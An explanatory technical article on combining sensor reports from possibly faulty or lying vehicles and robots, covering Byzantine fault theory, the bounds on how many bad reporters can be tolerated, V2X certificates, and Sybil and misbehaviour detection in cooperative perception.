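# Combining sensor reports when some reporters are faulty or lying: Byzantine-robust aggregation in cooperative driving and robot teams

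## Pooled sensing and the Byzantine fault

Collaborative perception means detecting objects from the combined sensor data of several vehicles or roadside units. The participants exchange observations over V2X, the radio links between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks, and each one merges the data it receives with its own. Teams of robots pool measurements in much the same way. Pooling lets a machine act on things it cannot see, but because it cannot check the reports itself, one broken or hostile participant can cause errors for the rest. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods combine such reports and still give a usable answer when some of the reporters misbehave in ways nobody predicted.

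Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A truck opposite it is also waiting to turn and hides the lane behind it. Another car is approaching in that lane at 15 metres per second. Three other connected vehicles are nearby. Vehicle A is waiting on the side road to the left and has a clear view of the hidden lane. Vehicle B is following the approaching car. Vehicle C is waiting on the side road to the right, where the truck blocks its view too. The turning car is the receiver, which combines the reports and acts on the result, and A, B and C are the reporters.

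The reports give the receiver several seconds' warning of the approaching car, so it waits. Without them, it would detect the car only when it came out from behind the truck, perhaps 20 metres away and little more than a second from the junction. C reports nothing in the lane, but C could not have seen anything there. A reporter's silence counts as evidence only if the reporter is an eligible observer, meaning it could have seen the place in question.

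Now suppose that B is faulty or hostile. When the lane is empty, B can report a car that isn't there (a ghost object), causing the receiver to stay stopped or brake unnecessarily. When the lane is occupied, B can try to suppress the real car (a removed object), and the receiver may turn into its path. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, produced both outcomes using recordings from three instrumented cars in a mock town for vehicle testing. They replayed the recordings through Baidu Apollo, a driving software package. In a right turn, a ghost car appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the vehicle. In a merge from a parking place, false data hid a passing car for the first 45 frames but failed for the last 5, too late to prevent a collision. These were two chosen cases in emulation, so they show that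 such a crash is possible but are little evidence of how often it would occur on a road.

### What the vehicles send

Most of this research uses LiDAR, a sensor that sweeps laser pulses around the vehicle and times their reflections. One sweep takes about 100 milliseconds and produces a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional positions where pulses struck something. Solid objects stop the pulses, so the region behind the truck stays blank. The points also get sparser with distance.

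A neural network then detects objects in the point cloud. In a common design, it divides the ground around the vehicle into a grid and condenses the points in each cell into a short list of learned numbers. This produces a bird's-eye-view feature map, an array of H × W cells with C numbers in each. Later layers use the map to output bounding boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence score. Because each cell still corresponds to a patch of ground, software can shift and rotate the map. But a person can't tell from a cell's numbers whether it covers a bumper or an empty lane.

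Vehicles can share data at any of three points along this chain, and the choice affects accuracy and what a bad reporter can do. The last two columns give the success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for a single attacker in simulated traffic.

| Level (name in the papers) | What a reporter sends | Practical trade-off | Ghost inserted | Real object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing (early fusion) | Point cloud | Common format, heavy use of bandwidth | 86.0% | 87.3% |
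| Feature sharing (intermediate fusion) | Feature map | Less data, but the receiver's network must be able to read it | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object sharing (late fusion) | List of boxes | Very little data, most detail lost | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Each figure comes from 300 scenes with three to five connected vehicles. The criterion for insertion was lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the target spot counted as a success. The 0.3% is low because a receiver that merges lists of objects keeps the approaching car if A lists it, even if B leaves it out. The 98.7% is high because the receiver also adds a box that only B reports. Raw and feature sharing mix the data before detection, so B's contribution can change what the detector finds in A's honest observations.

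Builders still have a reason to share more than boxes. Zhang and colleagues note that sharing raw data or features gives considerably better object detection than exchanging simple locations, and better detection was the reason for pooling. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) review about 400 publications and also credit sharing with reducing the effect of occlusion, but they caution that the evaluations rely heavily on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

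### Bringing the reports together

Each reporter measures positions relative to itself, so the receiver has to convert them to its own coordinates. Let reporter *j* have position $t_j$ and heading $\theta_j$ on a shared map, and let $R(\theta)$ be the matrix that rotates a point by the angle $\theta$. A point $p$ in the reporter's coordinates lies at $q = R(\theta_j)\,p + t_j$ on the map, and at $R(\theta_i)^{\top}(q - t_i)$ in the coordinates of receiver *i*. Errors in position and heading carry over into the result. A heading error of 0.2 degrees moves an object 50 metres away sideways by about 17 centimetres, which is tolerable for a car but more of a problem for a pedestrian.

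The reports also vary in age because the vehicles' sweeps do not start together and messages take time to arrive. The approaching car covers 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds, so the receiver has to move each reported object forward by its estimated velocity multiplied by the age of the report.

The receiver must also decide which reports describe the same object. With object lists, a typical matcher compares every pair of boxes, joins the pairs that are close enough together and treats the rest as separate objects. Closeness is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Take a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. If B's report is one sweep old and the receiver doesn't correct for the delay, the boxes from A and B share 5.4 square metres out of 10.8, an IoU of 0.5. After two sweeps the IoU falls to 0.2, and many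 matchers would register two cars. B would then seem to have reported a ghost when it had made an honest error, meaning a wrong report from a reporter that is neither faulty nor lying. Raw and feature sharing have no explicit matching step. Data about the same spot land in the same cell, or in the wrong one if the alignment is off.

These errors also affect defences. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that compares maps of free and occupied space from several vehicles, and tested it with half of the frames delayed by 100 milliseconds. In the ghost-object tests, with the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged) below 5%, it caught 35% of the anomalies without motion correction and 60% with it. The detector took 92 milliseconds from start to finish, and a new sweep arrives about every 100 milliseconds. This leaves very little time for a defence that requires vehicles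 to exchange several rounds of messages.

### Where the Byzantine fault comes from

The theory of reporters that may do anything comes from aviation. SRI, a Californian research institute, says NASA asked it in 1973 to build an experimental computer for the safety-critical functions of aircraft. NASA was studying fuel-saving designs with reduced stability margins, which would need continuous computer control to stay safe. The resulting machine was SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). Several processors ran each task and the system voted on their outputs, typically two out of three (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978, *SIFT*).

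Voting of this kind assumes that the working processors start from the same inputs and keep roughly the same time, but a faulty clock can break the second condition. In the traditional method, each of three clocks read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values. Suppose clock A reads 100 and clock B reads 102, while the faulty clock C shows 98 to A and 104 to B. A sees 98, 100 and 102, so its own value is the median and it changes nothing. B sees 100, 102 and 104 and also changes nothing. The two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. Wensley and colleagues report that no rule for three clocks can fix this.

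Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, stated the difficulty as a general problem. Each processor holds a private value, such as its reading of a sensor, and processors can communicate only in pairs. Every working processor must end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the list must give the value each working processor actually held. They called this interactive consistency. With three processors, one faulty processor can defeat any scheme unless the messages carry something like a signature. In later notes on the paper, Lamport recalled that engineers had generally assumed three processors were enough, and credited colleagues at SRI with formulating the problem before he arrived.

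The name came two years later, when *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast the processors as generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a common plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. Lamport thought a story would draw attention to the problem. According to his notes on the paper, the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read it. A member with a Byzantine fault may send anything, including different messages to different receivers.

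A Byzantine fault can occur without malice, despite the traitors in the story. On 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was being fuelled for mission STS-124, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second one did too, and during troubleshooting all four disagreed. NASA's *Test Stories* trace this to a cracked diode in a separate unit; none of the computers was faulty. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes a June 2020 incident to the same type of problem. All three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei, and the aircraft stopped ten metres short of the runway's end.

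### Milder faults, and the case for assuming the worst

Most broken sensors behave more simply than that. If B crashes, its messages stop, and the receiver loses a viewpoint but can notice the loss. If B's sensor sticks, it reports the approaching car at the same spot for seconds. If it turns noisy, the reported position jumps about. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, in *Sensor Faults*, looked for stuck, noisy and single-spike readings in four real sensor deployments. The rates varied widely, from under 0.01% of samples in one six-month dataset to close to 20% in a three-month one. A stuck sensor can be detected because its readings have no spread, and a noisy one because they have too much. Calibration errors are harder to catch. A sensor that is always off by the same amount still produces a normal-looking pattern, so the error can't be detected from its data without a reference value.

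The SIFT team refused to rely on a filter for each known kind of fault, for two reasons. Modern chips fail in subtle ways that a list of standard faults does not capture. The reliability they needed was also too high to demonstrate by testing, so they could exclude a behaviour, however far-fetched, only after proving it sufficiently improbable. Connected vehicles add a third reason, because an attacker will choose a behaviour that the filters miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an earlier defence in which vehicles took a majority vote on whether the shared data looked wrong. An attacker can get round it by sending the false data only to the victim, so that the other voters see nothing wrong.

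Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that tolerating arbitrary faults takes a lot of time and many messages, and that the only way to reduce both is to assume something about how parts fail. It also takes many honest reporters, and at a left turn A and B may be the only reporters available. Still, a guarantee that holds when one reporter behaves arbitrarily also holds when that reporter crashes, gets stuck or turns noisy. It is therefore the sensible starting point where a mistake can kill someone, even if a designer later relaxes it.

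### Being right and being in agreement

This research has two different goals, estimation and agreement, and papers do not always state which one they address. Let $x$ be the true distance of the approaching car from the junction, and $\hat{x}_i$ honest receiver *i*'s estimate of it. Estimation requires $|\hat{x}_i - x|$ to be small for each honest receiver. Agreement requires $\hat{x}_i = \hat{x}_j$, or at least a very small difference, for every pair of honest receivers.

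Receivers can agree on an estimate that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues state that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms ensure only that every processor uses the same one. An important input therefore needs several separate sensors as well as an agreement procedure. If B is the only source for the hidden lane and falsely tells everyone that it is empty, all the receivers can still agree that it is empty.

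Accurate estimates can also lead to conflicting decisions. Suppose the receiver and A are on crossing paths, and their rule is that the receiver goes first if the approaching car is more than 40 metres away and A goes first otherwise. If the true distance is 40 metres, and the receiver estimates 41 while A estimates 39, both vehicles pull out even though each estimate is off by only one metre. A good estimate is enough for a decision that the receiver makes alone, such as whether to wait for the approaching car, but vehicles or robots that commit to a joint plan also need to agree.

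### What a signature proves

A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key produced a message and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the message is true. The sender computes the signature from the message with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Certificates and their revocation determine which keys count. B's false report carries a valid signature because B is a genuine participant, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker in control of a vehicle changes the data before the protocol wraps and protects it. An uncompromised car with a miscalibrated LiDAR also sends its errors with valid signatures.

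Pease and colleagues made the same distinction in their model. With signatures, which they called authenticators, a faulty processor cannot pass on an altered copy of someone else's value without exposing itself, but it can still lie about its own. Signatures do provide evidence when a sender gives conflicting reports. If B tells the receiver that the lane is empty and tells A, for the same instant, that a car is coming, the two can compare messages and find B's signature on both. If B falsely tells everyone that the lane is empty, its messages are consistent, and only A's own view of the lane can expose the lie.

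## Setting the fault assumption: how many bad reporters can be tolerated

Every defence against Byzantine reporters assumes a limit on how many there are. The designer chooses f, the largest number of faulty reporters the system must withstand, and the guarantee holds only while at most f reporters are faulty. The minimum total number of reporters, n, depends on f and on the task. A single receiver that takes a majority vote about one spot needs n ≥ 2f + 1. Several receivers that must agree on the same value through unsigned messages need n ≥ 3f + 1.

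### Why one receiver needs an honest majority

Suppose that 2f reporters can see the hidden lane at the left turn, and that f of them report a car while the other f report an empty lane. If up to f reporters may be lying, the receiver can't tell whether a car is there and the second group is lying, or the lane is empty and the first group is lying. It gets the same messages in both cases, so any deterministic rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. A random choice doesn't help, because a rule that answers "car" with probability p is right with probability p when the car is there and 1 − p when the lane is empty, and one of those is at most a half.

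A majority vote needs 2f + 1 reporters to tolerate f faulty ones, because at least f + 1 are then honest and outvote the rest. This assumes that honest reporters are also right. An honest car that misses an approaching vehicle at long range casts the same vote as a liar, so if e honest reporters may be wrong, the minimum rises to 2(f + e) + 1. Each lost message requires only one extra reporter instead of two, because the receiver knows that the vote is missing.

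The same limit applies in control theory when several sensors measure a machine's state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) proves that no method can reliably reconstruct the state once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) gives the exact condition, which also covers sensors that each measure only part of the state. With s attacked sensors, the readings determine a unique state if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2s of them would still determine the state.

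If two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most s sensors treated as faulty, then at most 2s sensors would be treated as faulty in at least one of the explanations. The remaining sensors would be honest in both, so their readings would fit both states. This is impossible if those sensors are enough to determine the state. Adding sensors that measure other quantities does not increase the number of faulty sensors that can be tolerated.

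### Counting the cars that can see the spot

Only cars that can see the spot being reported count toward the 2f + 1 observers needed to tolerate f bad ones. Suppose a receiver cannot see around a corner and its designer has set f = 2, which requires five observers. Seven connected cars are in radio range, but only three can see the corner. If both bad cars are among those three, they outvote the honest one. The receiver can tolerate one bad car with three observers and none with a single observer.

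Counting all seven cars makes matters worse. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the corner and every car is honest. Three cars report the pedestrian, and the other four report nothing because a building blocks their view. If the receiver treats silence as a vote for "empty", it wrongly concludes, by four votes to three, that no one is there.

Three observers are still useful when f is 2. At most two of them can be lying, so if all three reports match, at least one comes from an honest car. More generally, any f + 1 matching reports include an honest one. The receiver is unable to decide only when the reports disagree. If every pair of the seven cars were equally likely to be the bad ones, both would be among the three observers in one case out of seven, but an attacker who can choose the corner can make this more likely.

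A receiver also has to establish who could see the spot. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust-scoring method in which each car declares its field of view along with its report. The method treats a missing object as evidence of absence only if the sender declared the place visible, and it does not treat a missing message as evidence. The attacker may lie about visibility too, though the threat model excludes a car that falsely claims it cannot see. In a vote, a car that makes this claim loses its influence. If two liars among five observers claim they cannot see the spot, three honest matching reports remain, which is still f + 1. A car that falsely claims it can see the spot is more dangerous because it gains a vote, so the receiver is safer working out visibility from positions and obstacles.

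The test data limit how large an f anyone can study. *V2X-PC* (2024) describes a simulated benchmark with two to seven cooperating agents in a typical scene. The real-world V2X-Real dataset, which *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (2026) uses, comes from two cars and two roadside units. These four reporters can tolerate only one liar, even when they all see the same object. Designers need to know what percentage of objects a given number of vehicles observe, and *V2X-Sim* (2022) reports this for up to five vehicles.

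Communication standards can reduce the count further. *A Survey and Tutorial of Redundancy Mitigation for Vehicular Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes rules from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, for deciding which objects a vehicle should include in its messages. The rules save bandwidth when several vehicles detect the same object, but the 2f + 1 bound requires those duplicate reports as votes. If a car leaves out an object because another car has already reported it, the receiver can no longer treat the omission as disagreement.

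### What a trusted reference changes

If the receiver can see the spot itself and its sensors work, it needs no vote, because its own view rules out one of the two worlds however many reporters lie. But it needs collaborative perception most in the places it cannot see. A reporter's honesty about visible places doesn't guarantee its honesty about hidden ones, since B can report truthfully on everything the receiver can check and lie only about the hidden lane. Liu and colleagues concede that when one honest observer contradicts one liar and the two have similar trust, their method may be unable to tell which is which.

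A roadside unit can extend the trusted view into the hidden lane. It may be easier to trust than a passing car if a road authority maintains it, but trusting it completely means setting f = 0 for every spot that only the unit can see. False reports from a miscalibrated or compromised unit would then go undetected there. Zhang and colleagues note that their attack results also apply when roadside computing devices replace some of the vehicles.

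*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats even the receiver as untrusted, since an attacker can inject false returns into its LiDAR. The method assumes that the first frame is correct and checks each later frame against the last good one. In normal driving, matched boxes make up about 80% of all the distinct boxes detected in two successive frames, but under the paper's attacks they rarely exceed 30%. The method allows all but one of the vehicles to be malicious.

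This doesn't contradict the 2f + 1 bound, because the earlier frame serves as a trusted reference. A lie already present in the first frame becomes part of that reference. The similarity score is also a weak test for a single false object. Adding one false car to a scene of 20 leaves the similarity at 20/21, or about 0.95, if nothing else changes. Yu and colleagues assume an attack that distorts detections as widely as possible, which is much easier to notice.

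### Why several receivers need more

When several receivers commit to a joint plan, a liar can tell each one something different. Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. With three generals and one traitor, no method meets both conditions.

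A loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor instead, he can tell Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on his order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same argument with the lieutenants exchanged, Lieutenant 2, who has an order to retreat and hears of an order to attack, must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

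Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms often go wrong, and they refer readers to their 1980 paper for the rigorous proof. They then extend the result to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control at most f parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. At least 3f + 1 generals are therefore necessary. The same bound applies if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, so it also applies to cars that need only nearly equal distance estimates.

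Four generals can tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three versions he holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same result. Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of relaying. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone takes 120 messages to distribute one general's value. A broken link between two participants also counts toward the fault limit f, because it looks the same as a faulty participant.

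Signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 participants, because a traitor can no longer alter an order that he relays. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants exchange them and apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of traitors, given enough rounds of relaying. A signed report can be false, though, so finding out what is at a spot still takes 2f + 1 observers.

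A shared radio channel has a similar effect. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) studies networks where all neighbours of a sender hear the same message. If everyone can hear everyone, 2f + 1 participants are enough to agree on a value that some honest participant held; incomplete networks have further conditions. V2X radio doesn't guarantee this property, because an attacker may be able to send false data to a single victim, as Zhang and colleagues assume. Khan and colleagues also cover a mixed case in which some of the faulty participants can send different messages to different neighbours.

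| Task | Whom n counts | Minimum n | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One receiver learns what is at a spot by majority | Eligible observers of the spot | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Receivers agree on what a sender reported, unsigned private messages | Everyone who takes part in the exchange | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Receivers agree on what a sender reported, signed messages | Everyone who takes part in the exchange | None (trivial below f + 2) | – | – |

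At the corner, n is seven for reaching agreement but three for the majority vote on what was seen. Seven cars are just enough to agree through unsigned messages with two traitors among them, because a car that cannot see the corner can still relay messages about it. But if both traitors are among the three observers, the honest cars can all end up with identical copies of the three reports, take the majority, and agree that the corner is empty while the pedestrian is standing there.

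### Choosing f

For accidental faults, a designer can start from failure rates. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) does this for groups of servers that keep working as long as a majority is up. The arithmetic is the same for a majority of observers. If each of three members fails independently with probability 1%, a majority is sound 99.97% of the time. At 8%, this drops to 98.18%, and the group needs nine members to get back to 99.97%.

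Frank and colleagues also point out that real faults are often not independent, but cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. Suppose a bad update has a 0.1% chance of corrupting every car of one make. For three observers of that make, this risk is larger than the 0.03% risk from independent faults, and adding more cars of the same make doesn't reduce it. It then makes more sense for f to count faulty makes than faulty cars.

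We cannot estimate the number of attackers from a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that controlling every car around a victim on a busy road would be too impractical and expensive. This is a reason to expect some honest reporters, but not an honest majority at each corner, particularly at night or on a quiet road. The argument also assumes that one attacker cannot pose as several cars.

Yu and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, k, while driving. In each frame, the receiver splits the vehicles into two groups, runs detection on each group's data and compares the results with its reference. With a random split, a given group is clean with probability of about $2^{-k}$, because all k attackers must land in the other group. The receiver measures the share of clean results, η, and estimates $k \approx \log_2(1/\eta)$. In a trial with five vehicles and one attacker, η was 0.491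 after 40 frames (about four seconds), giving an estimate of 1.03. With four attackers, η was 0.045 after 21 frames, giving 4.5. The estimate depends on the reference being sound.

The limit must also specify which group of participants it covers. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) defines a set of bad participants as f-total if it has at most f members in the whole network, and f-local if each participant outside the set has at most f of them as neighbours. A total limit of two is plausible for a team of ten robots but not for a city with thousands of connected cars. A local limit lets the number of bad cars grow with the fleet as long as they are spread out, but several hostile cars travelling together can exceed it. For perception, the limit has to hold among the observers of each spot, so even a neighbourhood is too coarse.

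### What a wrong f costs

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analysed how misjudging the number of bad senders affects computers that train a model together by sending numerical updates to a server. Let $\hat f$ be the number of bad senders that the server assumes and f the true number. If $\hat f$ is too small, the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose cars combine distance reports with a rule that discards the $\hat f$ highest and $\hat f$ lowest values and averages the rest. Five honest cars report 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres, and two liars report 1,000. With $\hat f = 2$, the result is 41 metres. With $\hat f = 1$, one false value remains and the result is 232 metres, which the liars can raise without limit by reporting larger distances.

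If $\hat f$ is too large, the cost is bounded but real. Chen and colleagues measure the squared distance between the combined value and the honest average, as a multiple κ of the variance among the honest reports. They prove that a rule built to withstand $\hat f$ bad senders can guarantee no κ below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

With seven reporters and no liars, this is 0.17 for $\hat f = 1$ and 0.75 for $\hat f = 3$. The added error is zero when the honest reports are identical and grows as they spread out. Some rules, such as the median, don't take $\hat f$ as a setting, but they still need an honest majority.

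*Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving BFT Consensus with Unknown Participants* (2024) deals with agreement protocols for groups whose members don't know everyone taking part. Without a value for f, a member cannot tell whether it has heard from enough others to stop waiting, because a silent participant may be faulty or merely slow. The protocol may then never finish, or two groups may separately reach different answers.

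At the corner, f, the assumed maximum number of bad reporters, determines how the receiver uses the three observers' reports. Suppose two observers report the corner empty and one reports a pedestrian. With f = 1, the receiver accepts the majority and drives on, and could hit a pedestrian if both "empty" reports are false. With f = 2, it must treat the corner as possibly occupied and slow down, so a single liar or honest error can delay it every time. With f = 3, even three matching reports might all be false, so the receiver cannot rely on the other cars' reports.

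## Controlling who may report

The limits in the previous section hold only if each vehicle counts once. At the corner, two honest observers outvote one liar, but if the liar also reports under two invented names, the false report wins three to two. V2X systems therefore restrict who may send messages by issuing credentials that any receiver can check.

### Certificates and pseudonyms

With each signed message, a connected vehicle sends a certificate, a small file in which an authority vouches for the sender's public key. The receiver checks the signature on the message, then the authority's signature on the certificate, and so on up to a root authority that it already trusts. It also checks that the certificate has not expired and is not on a list of revoked certificates.

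Giving each car one permanent certificate would make it easy to count the cars reporting, but also to track them, because cars broadcast their position up to ten times a second. Each car therefore has a long-term enrolment certificate, which it shows only to the authorities, and a stock of pseudonym certificates for its messages. The pseudonyms contain no name or registration number, and the car switches between them so that a listener can't easily follow it. *EU CCMS Security Policy*, a guide from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport, lists short-lived pseudonyms for routine messages among the European requirements.

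The secret keys also need protection, since a thief who copied them could send valid messages from any device. European rules require a security evaluation of the radio unit, mainly of its firmware and the hardware module that stores the keys (Majala, Kilpiö and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation model and deployment requirements of the C-ITS system in Finland*). The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS station* (2026) specifies such an evaluation for vehicles.

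### Europe and North America in 2026

In the EU system, the European Commission approves root authorities, then signs and publishes a list of them. Root authorities can be companies or public bodies, and they authorise the organisations that enrol vehicles and issue pseudonyms. Independent auditors examine every authority when it applies and at least every three years afterwards. Because all vehicles use the same list, a Finnish car can check a message from a car with French credentials.

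Credentials for pilots have been available since 2020, and registration for production credentials opened in December 2024, according to Majala and colleagues. The European Commission also has its own root authority, which the IT company Atos runs under a contract that ends in 2026 at the latest. In May 2026, the Commission invited bids to continue the service. The tender notice, *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System EU root Certification Authority* (2026), describes this root as serving the testing environment and supporting migration if attackers compromise another root. In July 2026, the Commission website that publishes the trust list still carried a notice that it was a pilot.

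North America had no commonly accepted certificate policy as of July 2025, according to *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies. Several providers had written their own. If two cars get their certificates from providers that don't trust each other's roots, the cars can't trust each other's messages. At the left turn, the receiver could then lose vehicle A's honest report of the hidden lane. 5GAA has drafted a common policy, which would also give outside auditors a standard to check providers against.

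Organisations that share a policy may still apply it badly. Security researcher Q Misell gave a talk on the key infrastructure of C-ITS, the European term for connected-vehicle services. Laskov's short summary from December 2026, *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, reports that the architecture is sound but its implementation is a problem, and that the weakest link is the organisations responsible for establishing trust. The summary gives no cases to support this. Majala and colleagues found some evidence of implementation problems. The commercial central stations and data-exchange servers they examined did not yet fully comply with the European policies, partly because of gaps in the technical specifications.

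Outsiders may also struggle to find out which organisations have a current audit certificate. The *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* from the German auditor TÜV NORD shows two Volkswagen certificates with an expiry date of 27 February 2026. Customers decide which certificates appear there, so a reader can't tell from the list whether Volkswagen has renewed them.

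### One vehicle posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many reporters. An attacker who holds several valid pseudonym certificates can do this without forging any. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) describes an attacker who uses many certificates from the same period at once to create a fleet of ghost vehicles or gain undue influence over a reputation system. Pseudonyms are designed to be hard to link, which protects drivers from tracking but also hides that all these messages come from one car.

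Limiting how many certificates a car can have valid at once limits how many observers it can pretend to be. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, once planned to give each car 20 rotating certificates a week. One hostile car could then pose as 20 observers, and a majority vote would need at least 21 honest ones to defeat it. With fewer certificates, the vote is safer, but a listener can more easily learn a car's whole set and recognise the car. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that NHTSA's plan achieved neither privacy nor trustworthy messages.

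Certificates whose validity periods do not overlap would allow each car only one name at a time. But a car that changed its name every five minutes would need 2,016 certificates a week, and an attacker who stole credentials from three cars could still use three names at once.

A receiver can also check names without relying on certificates, by comparing their radio signal strength over time. If 20 names share one antenna, their signals strengthen and fade together as the car moves, so the receiver can group the names whose signal histories match. *A Sybil Attack Traceability Detection Scheme Adapted to Vehicle Pseudonym Change Strategy* (2025) notes that the surroundings affect these measurements and that the methods work poorly in dense traffic. Two real cars a few metres apart in a queue can also have similar signal histories.

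The paper uses movement patterns instead. A roadside unit collects the messages sent under each pseudonym and calculates features such as distance covered, speed variation and the number of missing messages. A machine-learning classifier sorts the pseudonyms into normal vehicles, fakes and attackers. To help find the attacker behind the fakes, the method also builds a graph of which pseudonyms were near each other and which received each other's messages. The attacker's car does not receive messages from its own fakes, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the graph.

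In simulated traffic where cars changed pseudonyms every 60 seconds, over 95% of the pseudonyms that the classifier labelled as fake were fake, even with only two messages from each. The full method identified 92.7% of attackers on average. In a comparison of recording lengths, it found 90% with 20 seconds of data, 95% with 60 seconds and 78% with 300 seconds. An earlier method, which looks for messages sent from the same source, found 97% of the fakes in 20 seconds, but only 35% of the pseudonyms it flagged were fake. It reached 99.6% with 300 seconds of data, far longer than a car waits at a junction.

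These results come from one type of attack, in which the fakes change speed and position abnormally. Fakes that followed a recording of a real drive would be harder to detect. The classifier also uses the average position of each track, so it may have learned the particular roads in the simulation.

### Checks on a single message

Before any vote between vehicles, the receiver can check each message against physical limits and earlier messages from the same pseudonym. ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehaviour Detection* (2020) reviews such checks. They can also flag honest vehicles, as these examples show.

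| Check | A report that fails | An honest report that may also fail |
|---|---|---|
| Radio range | Sender claims to be farther away than its signal can travel | Unusually good reception |
| Speed | Car travelling at 100 metres per second | Brief GPS error |
| Position jump | Car moves 10 metres in 100 milliseconds | GPS recovers after a tunnel |
| Sudden appearance | First message comes from only 20 metres away | Car leaves a garage or changes its pseudonym |
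| Overlap | Two cars occupy the same space | Position errors in a tight queue |

The position check can use the reported speed. Let $p_k$ be the reported position in message $k$, $v$ the reported speed, $\Delta t$ the time since the previous message and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. On a straight road, the message passes if

$$\bigl|\,\lVert p_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - v\,\Delta t\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

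A car travelling at 15 metres per second and sending a message every 100 milliseconds should move 1.5 metres between messages. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1 metre, a 10-metre jump fails the check, and so does a stuck sensor that repeats the same position while reporting the same speed. But an error of just under a metre in every message would pass, and could add up to nearly 10 metres in a second, so the receiver also needs to run the check over longer intervals.

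5GAA warns that an attacker who knows the algorithm can keep its false data below the threshold. A tighter threshold limits this but flags more honest vehicles. If B invents a car that approaches steadily at 15 metres per second, the car can pass every check in the table because it behaves like a real one.

### Messages that list other road users

These checks were designed mainly for messages in which a car describes itself. A collective perception message, the standardised form of object sharing, instead lists other road users the sender has detected, such as a pedestrian with no radio. It gives the sender's position, the range and viewing angles of its sensors, and the position, speed and size of each object. It can also list areas the sender found to be free.

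*V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) found that European standards work covered misbehaviour checks for self-reports and event warnings but left checks for collective perception to a future version. The rules required a signature on every collective perception message but did not specify how to detect false contents. ETSI's 2020 study had discussed the problem only in an annex, which listed some open issues.

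Ansari and colleagues proposed that receivers check whether each reported object lies within the sender's declared sensor range. But an attacker can also lie about the range. If its sensors reach 100 metres, it can declare 200 and report an object at 190, and a single receiver cannot disprove this. They suggested adding sensor capabilities to the certificate, so that an authority vouches for them. A false report of free space is also hard to check, because the receiver needs a line of sight to that space.

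Another proposed check compares two senders whose sensors cover the same place. If only A lists an object there, either A invented it or B left it out, so the check raises suspicion of both. The check could also classify an honest B as misbehaving if an attacker has blinded B's sensors, making B omit objects it should have seen.

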